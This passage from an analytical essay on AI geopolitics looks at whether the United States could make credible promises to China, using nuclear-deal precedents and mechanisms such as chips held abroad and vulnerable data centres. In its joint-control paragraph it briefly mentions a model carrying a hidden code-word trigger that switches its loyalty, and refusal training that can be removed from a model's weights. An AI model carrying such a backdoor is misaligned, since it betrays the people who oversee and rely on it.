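| Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine, December 1994 | Gave up about 1,900 strategic warheads by June 1996 | Promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders and not attack it | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022 |
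| Nuclear deal with Iran, July 2015 | Removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and most of its enriched uranium | Relief from sanctions | The United States left in May 2018 |

#### North Korea

Both sides broke or stretched the Agreed Framework. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after it was signed. Many of them opposed the deal, and they later restricted its funding. Fuel oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the promised reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea secretly sought equipment to enrich uranium, another way to produce material for a bomb. The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002. North Korea expelled inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 tested a bomb.

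North Korea's plutonium freeze held for eight years, during which the frozen reactor and the larger ones under construction might otherwise have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. Each side could stop complying if the other did, which probably helped the deal last but also meant that North Korea could restart its reactor within months. An AI deal that held for eight years would be a great success if researchers solved alignment in that time, but a disaster if a hidden programme built advanced AI first.

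#### Ukraine

Ukraine gave up its warheads in return for promises it could not enforce. The Budapest Memorandum offered "assurances", a word American negotiators chose because it implied less than a guarantee. The signatories promised to take any nuclear attack on Ukraine, or threat of one, to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The United States and Britain never promised to fight for Ukraine, though they later gave it a great deal of military aid.

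Keeping the nuclear weapons was a weaker option for Ukraine than it looks today. Russia had the codes needed to launch the missiles, and keeping the warheads would have isolated a poor new country. Ukraine also received fuel for its nuclear power plants and help with the cost of disarming. Kazakhstan signed a similar memorandum and nobody has invaded it. But it is hard to dispute the lesson many governments have drawn, which is that Russia, the stronger state, kept its promise for 19 years and broke it when it wanted to, after Ukraine had given up the weapons it could have bargained with.

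#### Iran

The Iran deal is the closest parallel to an American promise about AI, because President Trump broke his predecessor's commitment while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The risk had been public from the start. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter in March 2015 that the next president could cancel it.

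The Iran nuclear deal included an automatic penalty. If any party complained to the Security Council of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest cite this "snapback" as a precedent for automatic penalties, and it worked as designed in September 2025, when sanctions returned after Britain, France and Germany triggered it. But the penalty applied only to Iran. When the United States left the deal, it lost some standing with its allies but faced no automatic penalty.

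Iran could respond to the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal because it had kept its centrifuges and scientists. It waited a year, then began to exceed the deal's limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium close to the level needed for bombs. That gave it some bargaining power but did not bring back lasting sanctions relief or prevent American and Israeli attacks in 2025 and 2026. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that America must face a penalty for breaking its promise, and that a weaker state's ability to restart its programme may not protect it.

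These cases are famous partly because they failed, so they make strong states look less reliable than they are. But none of them suggests that great strength makes a promise more believable. In all three, the weaker state did the most when it had few alternatives, as the second example predicts, and got the least from promises that nobody could enforce.

### Ways to make a promise hold

*Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends dividing a deal into small, reversible steps. Suppose each side's contribution is worth 100 to the other. If China delivers everything first, the United States can take 100 and give nothing in return. If both deliver in ten equal parts, a side that cheats gains at most 10 and loses the rest of the deal. A reversible step might be for China to halt its most advanced AI work without dismantling it, so that it could resume if the United States broke its word. Dividing the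 deal works only if no single step is decisive. Baruch's plan had stages, but it left the most important one, the Americans giving up the bomb, until last.

The leader can place valuable assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest show that even an exploitative leader would then keep its promise, if the deposit is worth at least as much as the gains from exploitation. The deposit works whether the leader's intentions are good or bad, so it does not have to reveal them. But it would have to be huge, and a leader rich enough to afford gifts easily could also more easily afford to lose a deposit. A country with a decisive advantage might also take the assets back by force, unless the holder could destroy them as soon as it noticed a violation.

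Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to keep American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. The share of chips kept there matters a great deal. If American computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently has, the United States could replace a lost fifth of its chips in less than three months. Replacing half would take almost nine months, and replacing 90% about 29 months. Few presidents would agree to put more than a small share of the country's chips at risk.

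**Joint control.** A leader that needed the follower's consent to run its best systems would have less opportunity to break its promise, but the follower would have to check that the controls were real. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a state behind in AI would find it hard to judge an offer to share the proceeds, and that the leader would be reluctant to hand over its model for inspection because its bargaining power comes from that model. A model might also contain a hidden instruction to switch its loyalty when given a code word. Shulman suggests that a weaker AI that the follower trusts could cross-examine the leader's stronger one, under rules that make lies easy to catch. Researchers would have to show that this works before any state relied on it for its survival.

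Governments could also train AI systems to refuse orders that violate another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest consider this a useful signal but a weak guarantee, because developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably and anyone with the weights can easily train the refusal away. The leading state could also build a new system without the restriction. Simple limits on weapons are easier to check. Making a missile disable itself over Chinese territory requires only location data, but restricting it to self-defence requires a judgement about who started the war.

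**Vulnerable data centres.** Under Plan A, each side could destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal. Patell and Guest describe an automatic version, such as a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. This is one of the few remedies that could still hurt a leader with a decisive advantage, and it would expose the United States to the kind of penalty that the Iran deal lacked. But false alarms would be very dangerous, and a rival might trigger the switch on purpose. The follower would also have to keep watching and rearming indefinitely, in case the leader defended old sites or built secret ones. Powell notes that a state may choose war when guarding against a threat for ever would be a greater burden than trying to remove it.

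Domestic law could make it harder for the United States to break its promises. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon than Obama's nuclear deal with Iran, though the United States has left treaties too, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require presidents to consult it before any first strike, and remove the exceptions that let them delay reporting covert action. These laws would make a sudden betrayal more difficult, but would not help if Congress and the voters supported it.

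#### Promising early

Most of these commitments are best made before the lead becomes decisive, while the follower can still punish a breach. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that any front-runner soon looks like a threat to states that lack adequate assurances, and calls early cooperation "the cheapest antidote". *Sharing the AI Windfall* says the United States could build a record of keeping smaller promises about AI in the next few years. It also warns that the usual tools may all fail once a state can break its commitments with almost no consequences.

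A promise made early has to survive more elections, so its benefits should also start early. A later president would find it harder to take back chips placed abroad in 2027 than to ignore a pledge to share the profits of superintelligence in 2040.

The United States can make more believable promises to China under a verified ban on both countries than under a deal that restrains only China. During a joint halt, the United States does not gain the power that would tempt it to cheat, and China can resume its own work if the payments stop. If the United States kept developing AI, China's ability to respond would shrink every month, so China would have much less reason to believe promises about what the United States would do after winning. The hardest promise to secure is the one that covers the end of the ban, when development resumes and one side may again pull ahead.

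### How governments could find out

The United States could make a small promise now that a later government would have to keep. For example, it could promise several countries, including China, a fixed amount of computing power for medical research each year until 2032, without asking for anything in return. The next president would take office in January 2029. If the country kept providing the computing power after that, while its lead grew, this would be some evidence that strong states keep small promises. It would be little evidence that they keep promises that affect the balance of power.

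In a tougher test, the United States could deposit 5% of its newest AI chips in a neutral country, under rules that let the host switch them off after a specified violation. If Chinese officials offered more in return for this than for a gift of the same value, that would be good evidence that they care more about penalties than about generosity. If they offered nothing for either, the deposit might be too small or they might still hope to win the AI race themselves, and negotiators could vary the size of the deposit to see which.

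Researchers could learn more from games than they have so far. In one version, the leader's power would grow until the follower could no longer punish it, and in another the leader's power would stay the same. The organisers would secretly pay some leaders a bonus for exploiting followers, then measure how often those leaders still made generous offers. The measured rate would replace the 20% assumed in the first example. The players could include retired American and Chinese officials, whose guesses about each other matter more than those of students.

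Historians could also collect a representative sample of promises that strong states have made to weaker ones, including the uneventful ones that were kept. For each promise, they would record how unequal the two states were when it was made, whether the gap later grew, and whether the weaker state could punish a breach. If strong states broke promises no more often after their advantage grew, the commitment problem would look less serious than Powell's theory suggests. If they broke promises mostly when the gap widened quickly, a follower would be right to demand its share of the benefits before the leader's advantage grew.
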